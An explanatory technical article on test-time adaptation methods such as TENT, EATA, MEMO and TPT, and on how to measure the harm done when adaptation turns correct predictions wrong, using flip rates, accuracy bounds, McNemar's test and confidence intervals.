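# Harmful test-time adaptation: how updates turn correct predictions wrong, and how the harm is measured

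## What test-time adaptation changes when a model meets a new input

Test-time adaptation changes a trained machine-learning model, or its prediction, during deployment, using the unlabelled inputs it receives. The source model is the trained model before any such change. Adaptation usually aims to recover accuracy that the source model loses when new inputs differ from its training data. It can also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, and an average over many inputs can hide this.

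Distribution shift is a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that is trained on X-ray images from one machine and then used in a hospital on images from another. The diseases are the same, but the images may differ in contrast or noise, which can lower accuracy.

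The hospital can't train the model further on new images in the usual way, because it has no correct diagnoses for them at the moment of prediction. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) point out that a model must make predictions before anyone can collect and annotate the new data. The original training data often can't be used either, because the developer withholds it for privacy, profit or bandwidth, or because processing it again would take too much computation. Wang and colleagues call this setting, in which only the model's parameters and the unlabelled test inputs are available, fully test-time adaptation.

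Much of the research uses ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 50,000 photographs in 1,000 categories, each altered by 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C does the same with 10,000 small images in ten categories. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, classifies 39.2% of ImageNet-C correctly without adaptation.

### Recomputing batch-normalization statistics

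An image classifier passes each picture through a stack of layers, and each layer outputs many channels, which are grids of numbers that track particular visual features. Many networks include batch-normalization layers, which keep every channel on a standard scale. Such a layer subtracts the channel's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β:

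x′ = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

During training, the layer estimates μ and σ from each batch, the group of images that the network processes together. At deployment, it normally uses fixed values from the training set. These values don't match the statistics of foggy or noisy images, so the later layers receive inputs outside the range they were trained on.

Batch-normalization adaptation takes in a batch of unlabelled test images, recomputes μ and σ for every channel from that batch, and outputs predictions for the same images. All the learned weights stay as they were, γ and β included, and there is no gradient step. A small batch gives unreliable estimates, so Schneider and colleagues blend the old mean μₛ with the new mean μₜ:

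μ = (N · μₛ + n · μₜ) / (N + n)

Here n is the number of test images, and N is the number of images the training statistics count as. The variance is computed the same way. With N = 16, a single test image has a weight of 1/17, and a batch of 64 has a weight of 4/5.

With plenty of test images, this change alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%. But for the largest network in the study, which had trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, adaptation raised the benchmark's error score from 45.7% to 47.3%. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, tested the same idea independently and found weaker results on more natural shifts. They also note that fixed training statistics make each prediction independent of the rest of the batch. With recomputed statistics, the same X-ray can get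 a different diagnosis depending on which other images are in its batch.

### Minimizing entropy: TENT

TENT, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced, adds a gradient step to the recomputed statistics. A gradient step needs a loss, a number to push down, and ordinary training gets its loss by comparing predictions with labels. TENT uses the entropy of the predictions instead. If the model gives class k the probability p(k), the entropy is

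H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) log p(k)

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes and zero when it puts everything on one. With two classes, a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69, a 90/10 prediction 0.33 and a 99/1 prediction 0.06. TENT's loss is the mean over a batch of B images x₁, …, x_B:

L = −(1/B) Σᵢ Σₖ p(k | xᵢ) log p(k | xᵢ)

The entropy loss doesn't use labels. The case for minimizing it rests on an empirical finding by Wang and colleagues that, on corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates. But this is a tendency across many images, and the loss is just as low for a wrong prediction as for an equally confident right one.

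When a batch arrives, TENT's forward pass recomputes μ and σ and produces the predictions, which the system outputs. The backward pass then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the scales γ and shifts β, which are updated one step towards lower entropy. They make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. Because the update comes after the output, it affects only later batches unless the system runs the forward pass again. TENT needs a batch because the entropy of a single prediction can be reduced trivially by putting all the probability on the class that is already most likely. Sharing γ and β across many images makes this harder.

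TENT reached 44.0% error on ImageNet-C, against 49.9% for recomputed statistics alone. But the original paper also reports that TENT raised the source model's error from 71.3% to 79.8% on a shift from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers.

### Choosing which inputs drive the update: EATA

TENT learns from every image in the batch. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, found that images with very high entropy can make the adapted model worse, probably because their gradients are unreliable. Their method, EATA, therefore filters images before the gradient step.

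The first filter drops any image whose entropy exceeds 0.4 × ln C, where C is the number of classes. Since ln C is the highest entropy possible, the cut-off sits at 40% of the maximum. Among the images that remain, those with lower entropy get more weight. A second filter drops images whose predictions closely resemble a running average of earlier ones, as they would add little. EATA also penalizes movement away from the source model:

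penalty = Σⱼ ωⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼ⁰)²

Here θⱼ is an adaptable parameter, θⱼ⁰ is its source value, and ωⱼ is an estimate of how much the parameter matters for unshifted images. Niu and colleagues estimated ωⱼ from 2,000 unlabelled images, using the source model's predictions as labels.

EATA updates γ and β, as TENT does, but leaves some images out of the update, including those whose predictions are too uncertain to learn from. On the most severely corrupted ImageNet-C images, it needed about 25,000 backward passes per 50,000 images, compared with TENT's 50,000, and its error under Gaussian noise was 65.0%, compared with TENT's 71.6%. EATA still makes a prediction for every image, so the images left out of the update go through a model that other images have altered.

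How much EATA differs from related methods depends on its settings. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) re-implemented EATA on CIFAR-10-C and found that its accuracy differed on average by 0.09 percentage points from that of plain batch-normalization adaptation and by 1.08 points from TENT's. They suggest that the filtering left little effective adaptation. But they used the strict redundancy threshold that Niu and colleagues chose for ImageNet, not the looser one for CIFAR-10, so the result may reflect that threshold more than EATA in general.

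### Adapting to a single image: MEMO and TPT

A system that gets one image at a time has no batch to average over, so *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) makes a batch from the image itself. It creates B augmented copies, using random changes that should not alter what the image shows, and runs them all through the model. It then averages the B predictions and takes one gradient step to lower the entropy of that average. This step can change every parameter in the model. The model predicts on the original image only after this update.

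MEMO averages the predictions for all copies of an image before computing the entropy, and this order matters. Suppose the model is certain that one copy shows a cat and equally certain that another shows a dog. Each prediction has zero entropy, so a loss that averaged the entropies would already be at its minimum. The average prediction is 50/50, with an entropy of 0.69, so MEMO's loss pushes the model towards one answer for both copies. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of ImageNet categories, MEMO combined with a light form of batch-normalization adaptation lowered the error from 63.9% to 58.8%. With 64 copies, it took about a second per image.

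Test-time prompt tuning, or TPT, applies the idea to vision-language models such as CLIP. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both map their input to a list of numbers in a shared space. To classify a photograph, a user writes a short description of each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP assigns the highest probability to the description closest to the image. Researchers call the result a zero-shot prediction because CLIP was not trained on that set of categories. It serves as the source model's prediction.

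*Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Shu, Nie and colleagues, 2022) adjusts CLIP's prompt and leaves both encoders unchanged. The method, TPT, takes the original image and 63 random crops, keeps the 10% of views whose predictions have the lowest entropy, and averages those predictions. One gradient step then lowers the entropy of that average by changing the numerical representation of the four tokens in "a photo of a". CLIP's final output is its classification of the original image with the altered prompt.

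More than 20 methods for CLIP have followed. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, ran them in a shared codebase and sorted them by what they update. Some change parameters, as TPT does. Others leave the parameters alone and use a memory of earlier test images. A few change only the prediction, for instance by taking a vote among augmented views. In this comparison, TPT raised CLIP's accuracy from 66.7% to 68.9% on ImageNet and from 47.9% to 52.1% on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually hard photographs. On corrupted images, accuracy barely changed, from 25.51% to 25.55%.

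### Episodic and online adaptation

In episodic adaptation, the system adapts to one input or case, then resets to the source model. MEMO and TPT do this for each image. In online adaptation, the system processes a stream of inputs and carries the changes forward. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the current model predicts on the newest input, an unsupervised loss updates its parameters, and the updated model receives the next input. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also describes offline methods, which collect the whole test set and pass over it several times before giving final predictions.

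Carrying changes forward can account for most of a method's benefit. Niu and colleagues tested TENT on the most severe Gaussian noise. Its error was 71.6% online, with updates carried from batch to batch, and 85.4% when the model was reset after every batch. Recomputing statistics alone gave 84.5%, so in that test the gain came from accumulation and one isolated gradient step didn't help. With MEMO, however, when Zhang and colleagues let changes accumulate, the model tended to collapse into giving the same confident label to every image.

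The choice between episodic and online updates also determines which inputs a bad update can affect. An episodic update on one image can harm only the prediction for that image, while an online update can also harm predictions for later inputs. Even if the system restores the source model after each batch, images in the same batch can still affect one another's predictions because they share μ and σ.

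| Method, as usually run | What drives the update | What changes | Whose predictions can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-normalization adaptation | A batch of images | μ and σ | Every image in the batch |
| TENT (online) | A batch of images | μ and σ, then γ and β | The batch, through μ and σ; later batches, through γ and β |
| EATA (online) | The whole batch for μ and σ; only images that pass the filters for γ and β | As in TENT | As in TENT, including images the filters dropped |
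| MEMO (episodic) | Augmented copies of one image | All parameters | That image |
| TPT (episodic) | The most confident views of one image | Four prompt tokens | That image |

### The prediction before and the prediction after

The same methods apply to segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of an image, for example as heart or background. Two common scores measure how much the predicted region overlaps the true one. The Dice score is twice the area they share divided by the sum of their areas. Intersection over union (IoU) is the shared area divided by the area the two regions cover together, and mIoU is its mean over classes. If both regions have 100 pixels and share 80, Dice is 0.80 and IoU is 0.67.

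For any task, each input has two predictions, one from the source model and one that the system outputs after adapting. The source model is a better reference than the model just before the latest update because the source model doesn't change. In an online run, hundreds of earlier updates may already have changed the model, and a comparison with its most recent version would miss the harm they did.

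Published results mostly compare averages. Guha Majumdar and Saha compared accuracy separately for each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Batch-normalization adaptation, TENT and EATA each raised average accuracy by 12 to 13 points, but each did worse than the source model on six or seven combinations, mostly mild ones where the source model's accuracy was already at least 90%. On slightly brightened images, TENT lost 1.14 points, a net loss of 114 correct predictions out of 10,000. The researchers did not record results for individual images, so the number that went from right to wrong could be 114, or several times that if other images went from wrong to right. Some images may also have gone from right to wrong in combinations where accuracy rose.

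In *Should This Case Be Adapted?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted a segmentation model episodically to 230 cardiac MRI cases with a shift between scanner vendors, and examined the results case by case. The mean Dice score rose by 0.00006, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, and segmentation got worse in 58.7% of cases.

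## Comparing each prediction before and after an update

Wang and colleagues scored each cardiac case twice, once using the source model's output and once using the adapted model's, so they could count the cases that got worse. This comparison is simpler for a classifier because each prediction is either right or wrong. The comparison requires correct labels, so researchers run it on labelled test data.

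### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a system classifies 1,000 images, first with the source model and then with adaptation. Each image falls into one of four cells:

| | Correct after | Wrong after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct before** | 760 | 40 (harmful flips) | 800 |
| **Wrong before** | 50 (beneficial flips) | 150 | 200 |
| **Total after** | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is (760 + 40)/1,000 = 80% before the update and (760 + 50)/1,000 = 81% after it. The 760 images that stay correct count towards both figures, so they cancel in the difference:

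accuracy after − accuracy before = (beneficial flips − harmful flips) / N

Here that is (50 − 40)/1,000, or one percentage point. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) uses the same identity to compare two methods of producing formal specifications and calls the flips "fixes" and "breaks".

An accuracy table would show only the one-point gain. But the update also made 40 correct predictions wrong, which is 4% of all images and 5% of the 800 that the source model got right. An update that corrected ten images and harmed none would have produced the same gain.

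When there are more than two classes, an update can also change a wrong prediction into a different wrong prediction. Suppose this happens to 30 of the 150 images that stay wrong. Of the 120 changes that the system kept, 40 (a third) made a correct prediction wrong, 50 corrected a wrong one, and 30 didn't affect accuracy.

Those 30 changes count as negligible adaptation, though they may still matter to a user. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) studied updates from one version of a language model to the next. They argue that people learn to work around a model's mistakes, so replacing an old mistake with a new one harms them. Their extended flip rate is the share of all predictions that change and end up wrong, which is (40 + 30)/1,000 = 7% in the example.

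For outputs with a graded score, such as a summary or a segmentation, Echterhoff and colleagues subtract the old score from the new one for each input. They report the share of inputs whose score fell and the average fall, and the same two figures for inputs whose score rose. The change in the mean score is the share that rose times the average rise, minus the share that fell times the average fall. In the cardiac study, 58.7% of cases got worse while the mean Dice score barely moved, so the average gain among improved cases must have been at least 1.4 times the average loss among worsened ones.

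### What two accuracies reveal about harm

Most papers report accuracy before and after adaptation, but not the four cells. The accuracy before, a₀, and the accuracy after, a₁, still limit how large H, the share of all inputs with a harmful flip, can be.

Every harmful flip starts from a correct prediction, so H can't exceed a₀. Every harmful flip also ends in a wrong prediction, so H can't exceed 1 − a₁. In the other direction, if accuracy fell, harmful flips must account for at least the whole fall. Together:

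max(0, a₀ − a₁) ≤ H ≤ min(a₀, 1 − a₁)

In the worked example, accuracies of 80% before the update and 81% after it are consistent with any harm rate from 0% to 19%. At the upper end, the update would have corrected all 200 wrong predictions and made 190 right ones wrong. For TPT on ImageNet, where Huang and colleagues reported a rise in accuracy from 66.7% to 68.9%, the harm rate could be anything from 0% to 31.1%.

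Subgroup accuracies can raise the lower bound on H. Suppose half of the 1,000 images are clean and half are noisy, and accuracy falls from 90% to 86% on the clean half and rises from 70% to 76% on the noisy half. Overall accuracy still goes from 80% to 81%, but the clean half must contain at least 20 harmful flips, so H is at least 2%.

The upper bound comes down if the researchers also publish d, the share of predictions that changed at all. Nobody needs correct labels to compute d. Harmful and beneficial flips together can't exceed d, and their difference is the change in accuracy, so

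H ≤ (d − (a₁ − a₀)) / 2

If 120 of 1,000 predictions changed, this is (12% − 1%)/2 = 5.5%, compared with 19% from the accuracies alone. With only two classes, every changed prediction is a flip, so the formula gives H exactly.

Statisticians who study medical treatments and policies use a similar measure, the fraction negatively affected. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) defines it as the probability that an intervention worsens an individual's outcome. *What's the Harm?* (2022) points out that a change with an average effect of zero can still harm a sizeable group, and that even experimental data can only put bounds on the fraction. A patient either gets the treatment or doesn't, so nobody observes both outcomes for the same person. But an evaluator of test-time adaptation can run the models from before and after the update on the same images and count the predictions that go from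 correct to wrong. When researchers publish only averages, readers are left with bounds.

### The negative flip rate and its denominators

The usual name for the share of inputs with a harmful flip comes from work on software updates. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, considered a developer who replaces an old image classifier with a new one, and defined the negative flip rate over all N test inputs:

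NFR = (1/N) · (number of inputs that the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong)

Yan and colleagues found that the negative flip rate can be substantial even when accuracy doesn't change. Two ResNet-152 classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights both scored 78.3% on ImageNet, but gave different results for 10.4% of the images. The researchers assumed that half of these were negative flips and put the rate at 5.2%. That figure is right if the 10.4% counts only images that exactly one model classified correctly, because two equally accurate models must have the same number of flips in each direction. If it also includes images on which the two models made different mistakes, the rate was lower.

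*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to adaptation, with the source model as the old model. Echterhoff and colleagues also divide by all inputs. But *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses "negative flip rate" for the probability that the new model is wrong given that the old one was right, which divides by only the inputs the old model got right. In the worked example, the rate is 4% of all inputs, or 5% of the inputs that were correct at first.

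The gap between the two rates widens as the source model gets weaker. In the experiments by Sójka and colleagues, the source model classified only 18.0% of the most severely corrupted ImageNet-C images correctly. Even if adaptation turned every correct prediction wrong, the rate over all inputs would be only 18%. A rate of 4% over all inputs would mean that adaptation turned 22% of the correct predictions wrong on these images, compared with 5% in the worked example.

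Lafon, Vargas Hakim and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPTTA*, also measure harm as a share of the inputs that were correct at first, which they call the deterioration ratio. When they adapted CLIP online to CIFAR-10-C, the ratio rose above 30% with TENT and stayed below 7% with their own method, CLIPTTA. CLIP started at 60.2% accuracy, so losing 30% of its correct predictions would mean that about 18% of all images went from correct to wrong. TENT's accuracy averaged 56.4%, a net loss of 3.8 points. These figures suggest that beneficial flips offset much of the harm, though they don't combine exactly, because the ratio is a level that TENT reached during the stream and the accuracy is an average.

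Comparisons between models of different accuracy have a further problem, because a model that makes more errors has more chances to produce a harmful flip. Yan and colleagues therefore divide the negative flip rate by the rate they would expect if the two models' errors were independent:

relative NFR = NFR / (a₀ · (1 − a₁))

In the worked example, the relative rate is 0.04/(0.80 × 0.19), or 26%. For two ResNet-18 classifiers trained separately on the same data, Yan and colleagues found a negative flip rate of 6.44% and a relative rate of 30.5%. A relative rate well below 100% is normal because models trained on the same data tend to misclassify the same images.

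The same 40 harmful flips therefore support several different percentages:

| Divide the 40 harmful flips by | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 inputs | 4% | The chance that the update harms a random input |
| The 800 inputs correct at first | 5% | The chance that the update destroys a correct prediction |
| The 120 accepted edits | 33% | The chance that a change was for the worse |
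| The 152 expected if errors were independent | 26% | Harm compared with that from two models with unrelated errors |

Some papers use their own denominators. In *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (2026), overturned correct predictions make up 2.39% to 4.46% of a "hit set", so these percentages can't be compared with rates over all inputs.

### How often TPT changes the outcome

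Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?*, made this comparison for CLIP. They ran TPT on each image and checked whether the zero-shot and adapted predictions were correct. They called an adaptation harmful if it turned a correct prediction wrong, beneficial if it turned a wrong one correct, and negligible otherwise. They describe a negligible adaptation as one that leaves the prediction unchanged, but under their formula a change from one wrong class to another is also negligible.

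Negligible and harmful adaptations together made up more than 90% of the total on ImageNet and on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. Across 15 benchmarks, most images stayed correct or stayed wrong, and beneficial cases were typically about 5% or less. Jiang and colleagues concluded that most adaptation is wasted, and proposed a score for deciding which images to skip.

The 90% figure is a poor measure of harm because it combines negligible adaptations with harmful ones. The ImageNet accuracies give a rough idea of the split. Jiang and colleagues measured 66.72% before TPT and 68.88% after, so beneficial flips exceeded harmful ones by 2.16% of the images. If fewer than 10% of adaptations were beneficial, fewer than 7.84% were harmful and at least 82% were negligible. For example, if 5% were beneficial, 2.84% were harmful, which is a little over a third of all flips.

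CLIP classified two thirds of the ImageNet images correctly without adaptation, and no method could have improved those predictions. Even a perfect method would therefore have had a beneficial share of only 33.28%. A beneficial share of 5% would mean that TPT corrected about 15% of CLIP's mistakes.

Jiang and colleagues also compared TPT with three other methods for CLIP. For each method, they labeled every image according to whether adaptation was beneficial, or else negligible or harmful. The labels for any two methods matched on more than 90% of the images in every benchmark. The researchers infer that whether an image needs adaptation depends largely on the image and much less on the method.

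When beneficial cases are rare, though, high agreement is almost unavoidable. If two methods benefit shares p and q of the images, and the images are unrelated, they will agree on a share of

p · q + (1 − p) · (1 − q)

When p and q are both 5%, meaning each method helps 5% of images, chance agreement is 0.25% + 90.25% = 90.5%. Even if no image benefited from both methods, they would still agree on 90% of images. On a benchmark where each method helps 10% of images, chance agreement falls to 82%, and a result above 90% would be evidence of overlap.

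Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so it is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If two methods each help 5% of images, an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of 0.05, while 98% gives 0.79. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) reports kappa when it compares two language models on the same questions. Jiang and colleagues may still be right that the methods help the same images, but agreement of "over 90%" is not enough to show it.

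The agreement figure also can't show whether the methods harm the same images, because harmful and negligible cases share a label. Two methods could each harm 40 of 1,000 images, with none in common, and this scoring would count them as agreeing on all 80. A direct test would count how many of the images harmed by one method were also harmed by the other.

### Running the comparison

Both predictions must use the same image, crop, resolution and other preprocessing, so that any flip comes from the update alone. For CLIP, they must also start from the same prompt. If the source model used "a photo of a dog" and the adapted model started from a more elaborate description, the wording would cause some of the flips.

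The simplest method is to run a frozen copy of the source model beside the adapting system. For every input, the evaluator saves an identifier, the correct label, and both models' predicted labels and probabilities. The "after" prediction must be the one the system outputs. TENT's output comes from the forward pass before the gradient step, so a second pass after that step would measure predictions that no user received.

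Batch size and image order can affect accuracy in online adaptation. Sójka and colleagues tested CoTTA, another online method, on a sequence of ImageNet-C images repeated 20 times. The source model's accuracy was 18.0%, while CoTTA's was 52.8% with 64 images per batch and 3.8% with ten. By the lower bound above, CoTTA with the smaller batches must have harmed at least 14.2% of all inputs, which is 79% of those the source model got right. Sójka and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when images of the same class tended to arrive together.

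An evaluator who compares two adaptation methods should therefore give both the same images in the same order and batches. Repeating the run with several other orders shows how much the flips depend on the order. Methods that use random crops or other augmentations, such as MEMO and TPT, also need runs with several random seeds.

In an online run, the evaluator can also compare each prediction with the one from the model just before the latest update. This comparison misses harm from earlier updates, but it helps identify which update caused a flip.

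The flips counted at each update can add up to more than the flips between the source model and the final model. If one update turns a correct prediction wrong and a later one restores it, the step-by-step counts include one harmful and one beneficial flip, while the comparison with the source model shows neither. The number of beneficial flips minus the number of harmful flips does add up across updates, because it equals the change in the number of correct predictions.

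A third run can separate the effects of a method's parts. For TENT, an evaluator can also record predictions with only the normalization statistics recomputed, to see which flips were already present before the gradient steps had any effect.

### Testing the balance of flips

An update that does nothing useful on average could still show a gain of one point on a particular set of 1,000 images. McNemar's test measures how easily chance could produce such an imbalance. With b harmful flips and c beneficial ones, the null hypothesis is that each flip was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

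χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and its reference is the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses this form to compare two ways of scoring the same model. The images on which both predictions are right or both are wrong don't enter the formula, as they carry no information about which is better.

In the worked example, the statistic is (10 − 1)²/90 = 0.9, which gives a p-value of 0.34. A gap at least as large as the one between 40 and 50 would occur about a third of the time by chance, so there is no good evidence that the update improved accuracy.

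When there are few flips, an exact version of the test uses the binomial distribution directly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications* gives an example with 20 test items, eight fixes and one break. The chance of a split at least that uneven in nine coin tosses is 20/512, or 0.039. A lopsided split of nine flips can therefore be stronger evidence of a change in accuracy than a more even split of 90. With five flips or fewer, the p-value can't fall below 0.06, however they split. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment* skips the test when there are fewer than five flips.

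A researcher who tests many subgroups will also find some differences by chance. For the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, a significance threshold of 0.05 would produce three or four false alarms if nothing had changed. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) compared several language models on 1,664 patient-question pairs and used the Holm correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows.

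McNemar's test compares the number of harmful flips with the number of beneficial ones, but it doesn't measure the amount of harm. An update with 400 harmful and 400 beneficial flips gives a p-value of 1, and so does an update with four of each. An update can therefore turn many correct predictions wrong whether or not the test shows a significant improvement.

### Intervals for the harm rate

The harm rate needs its own confidence interval. For the 4% harm rate in the worked example, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is 3.0% to 5.4%. If harmed images are counted as a share of the images that were correct at first, the interval is 3.7% to 6.7%. If they are counted as a share of accepted edits, it is much wider, 26% to 42%, because there are only 120 edits. The interval for the change in accuracy is about −0.9 to +2.9 points, which includes zero. The evidence that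 this update harms roughly one image in 25 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it helps on average.

Confidence intervals matter most when a test finds no harm. If an update harms none of 100 cases, the exact 95% Clopper–Pearson interval still includes harm rates of up to 3.6%. Measuring harm only among inputs that were correct at first also shrinks the sample. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, this left Sheng and Lu with 43 to 125 problems per pair of models, including 10 to 17 harmful flips.

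The paired bootstrap is more flexible. The evaluator draws 1,000 images at random from the original 1,000, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For each image drawn, the evaluator keeps the predictions from both before and after the update. The evaluator then computes the harm rate on this sample, repeats the procedure several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *FutureBench* (2026) uses 5,000 such samples to compute an interval for the change in language models' answers under two prompts, and also applies McNemar's test to the flips.

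This procedure also works for quantities without a simple formula, such as the mean fall in Dice score, or the share of accepted edits that did harm, where the number of edits varies from sample to sample. The evaluator must keep each sample's two predictions together, because drawing the before and after results separately would widen the interval for the accuracy change from ±1.9 to ±3.5 points.

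### Images that are not independent

The methods so far treat each input as independent evidence, but many benchmarks contain related inputs. ImageNet-C contains 75 altered versions of each photograph, and a scan of one patient may supply dozens of image slices. If adaptation harms the prediction for one slice, it may well harm the predictions for neighbouring slices.

One remedy is to reduce each group to a single result. *PriorProof* (2026) showed raters some pairs of formal proofs three times, so it combined the repeats and ran McNemar's test on the 76 distinct pairs. Another remedy is to bootstrap whole groups, for example by resampling patients and keeping all of each patient's slices together.

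Correlated results can widen the interval considerably. When inputs come in groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the 1,000 images in the worked example were ten slices from each of 100 patients, with a correlation of 0.3, this factor would be 3.7. The slices would carry as much information as about 270 independent images, and the interval for the harm rate would widen from 3.0–5.4% to 2.2–7.1%.

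Online adaptation makes predictions depend on each other even when the images are unrelated, because images in a batch share statistics and each update carries forward to later batches. Bootstrapping the saved predictions shows how the result might vary with other images, but it treats the sequence of updates as fixed. The evaluator has to rerun the whole stream to measure how much that sequence varies.

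### When the output is random

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same model can be right about a question once and wrong the next time. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest of the language model Opus 5 without any update. On one set of 18 flawed items, the model correctly rejected nine in the first run and eight in the second. Although these totals are similar, seven verdicts changed, four from right to wrong and three from wrong to right.

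If an update doesn't change a model's probability p of answering a question correctly, comparing one answer from before the update with one from after will still show a harmful flip, from correct to wrong, with probability p(1 − p). This is 9% for p = 0.9 and 25% for p = 0.5. Running the source model twice measures how often these flips happen without an update, and only harmful flips beyond that rate are evidence against the update.

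Repeated sampling gives more detail. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared successive versions of two small language models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, with ten answers per question from each version. To decide which questions had changed, he borrowed the reliable change index from clinical psychology, which divides the change in a score by its standard error:

index = (share correct after − share correct before) / standard error of the difference

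He counted a change as reliable if the index was above 1.96 or below −1.96. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Performance reliably improved on 306 questions and reliably deteriorated on 254, or 12.7% of the total.

The index is too lenient for some questions because it uses one standard error for all of them. For the Qwen pair, a change of two answers out of ten was enough to count as reliable. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least two about half the time, even without an update. Cacioli acknowledges the single standard error as a limitation. But this limitation can't explain most of the Qwen result, because half of the questions that changed reliably moved by at least nine answers out of ten.

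Cacioli also checked how well single answers detect change, taking one answer per question from Llama 3 and its successor, Llama 3.1. He used greedy decoding, which removes randomness by always picking the most likely next word. The answers flipped on 329 questions. The index classed 83 of those as unchanged and found reliable changes on 179 questions that hadn't flipped. Those 83 questions are 25% of the flips but only about 5% of the unchanged questions, although the paper's abstract gives 25% as the share of unchanged questions.

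Greedy decoding and random sampling are different ways of using a model, so the mismatches aren't necessarily errors in the greedy results. Sheng and Lu chose greedy decoding because it makes the flips reproducible. If a deployed system also decodes greedily, its users would see the harmful flips found in the test. If the system samples its answers, the relevant harm is a drop in the probability of a correct answer, and measuring it requires several answers to each question both before and after the update.

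## Why an update can turn a correct prediction wrong

A language model that samples its words can change its answer without any update, but if a model always gives the same answer to the same input, a change must come from the adaptation. TENT, EATA, MEMO and TPT all take gradient steps that lower entropy, which makes the model more confident. Raising the confidence of a single prediction, taken alone, doesn't change the answer.

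### Sharpening a single prediction

A classifier gives each class k a score zₖ, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Raising zₖ by a small amount ε raises pₖ by about ε · pₖ(1 − pₖ) and lowers every other pⱼ by about ε · pⱼpₖ. Putting these changes into the formula for the entropy H gives its gradient:

∂H/∂zₖ = −pₖ (log pₖ + H)

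*Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) works through the derivation and points out that the gradient acts on every class, not only on those near the top. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so each logit changes in proportion to

gₖ = pₖ (log pₖ + H)

Suppose a model gives an image a 45% probability of showing a cat, 40% a dog and 15% a fox. The entropy H is 1.01, and g is +0.095 for cat, +0.038 for dog and −0.133 for fox. The step raises the cat logit more than the dog logit. Both rise because, as Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) note in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, the step raises the logit of every class whose probability is above e^(−H), which is 0.36 here.

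*CAMA* (Kang and Guo, 2026) proves that the top class's logit always increases its lead over the others. Entropy H is an average of −log pₖ, which is smallest for the top class, so log pₖ + H is at least zero for that class and its logit never falls. For any less likely class, log pₖ + H is smaller. If it is zero or negative, the class's logit doesn't rise. If it is positive, both factors in gₖ are smaller than the top class's, so the logit rises by less.

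A descent step taken directly on one input's own logits therefore never changes the top class, however large the step, so it can't make a correct prediction wrong or a wrong one correct. Those changes must come from parameters that link the logits, other views of the image, other inputs, or new normalization statistics.

### Parameters that affect several classes

An update changes a model's logits only through its parameters, and one parameter usually affects several logits. Suppose one weight belongs to a feature that separates dogs from foxes. Increasing the weight by 0.1 raises the dog logit by 0.1, lowers the fox logit by 0.1 and leaves the cat logit alone. If this is the only weight the method can change, gradient descent will increase it, because g is higher for dog than for fox.

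An increase of 0.2 changes the probabilities to 42% cat, 46% dog and 12% fox. This lowers entropy from 1.01 to 0.97, which is the method's goal, but it also changes the answer from cat to dog. A small step can do this only when there are at least three classes. With two, it can lower entropy only by making the more likely class even more likely, which leaves the answer unchanged.

In general, a small gradient step with learning rate η changes the logits by about

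Δz = η · J Jᵀ g

where J is the matrix that records how much each parameter moves each logit. The logits would move exactly in the direction of g only if J Jᵀ were a multiple of the identity matrix. Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured it for CLIP with TPT's adjustable prompt, using 96 logits, and found that 96% of its weight lay off the diagonal. The actual logit changes had the same sign as g only 61.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

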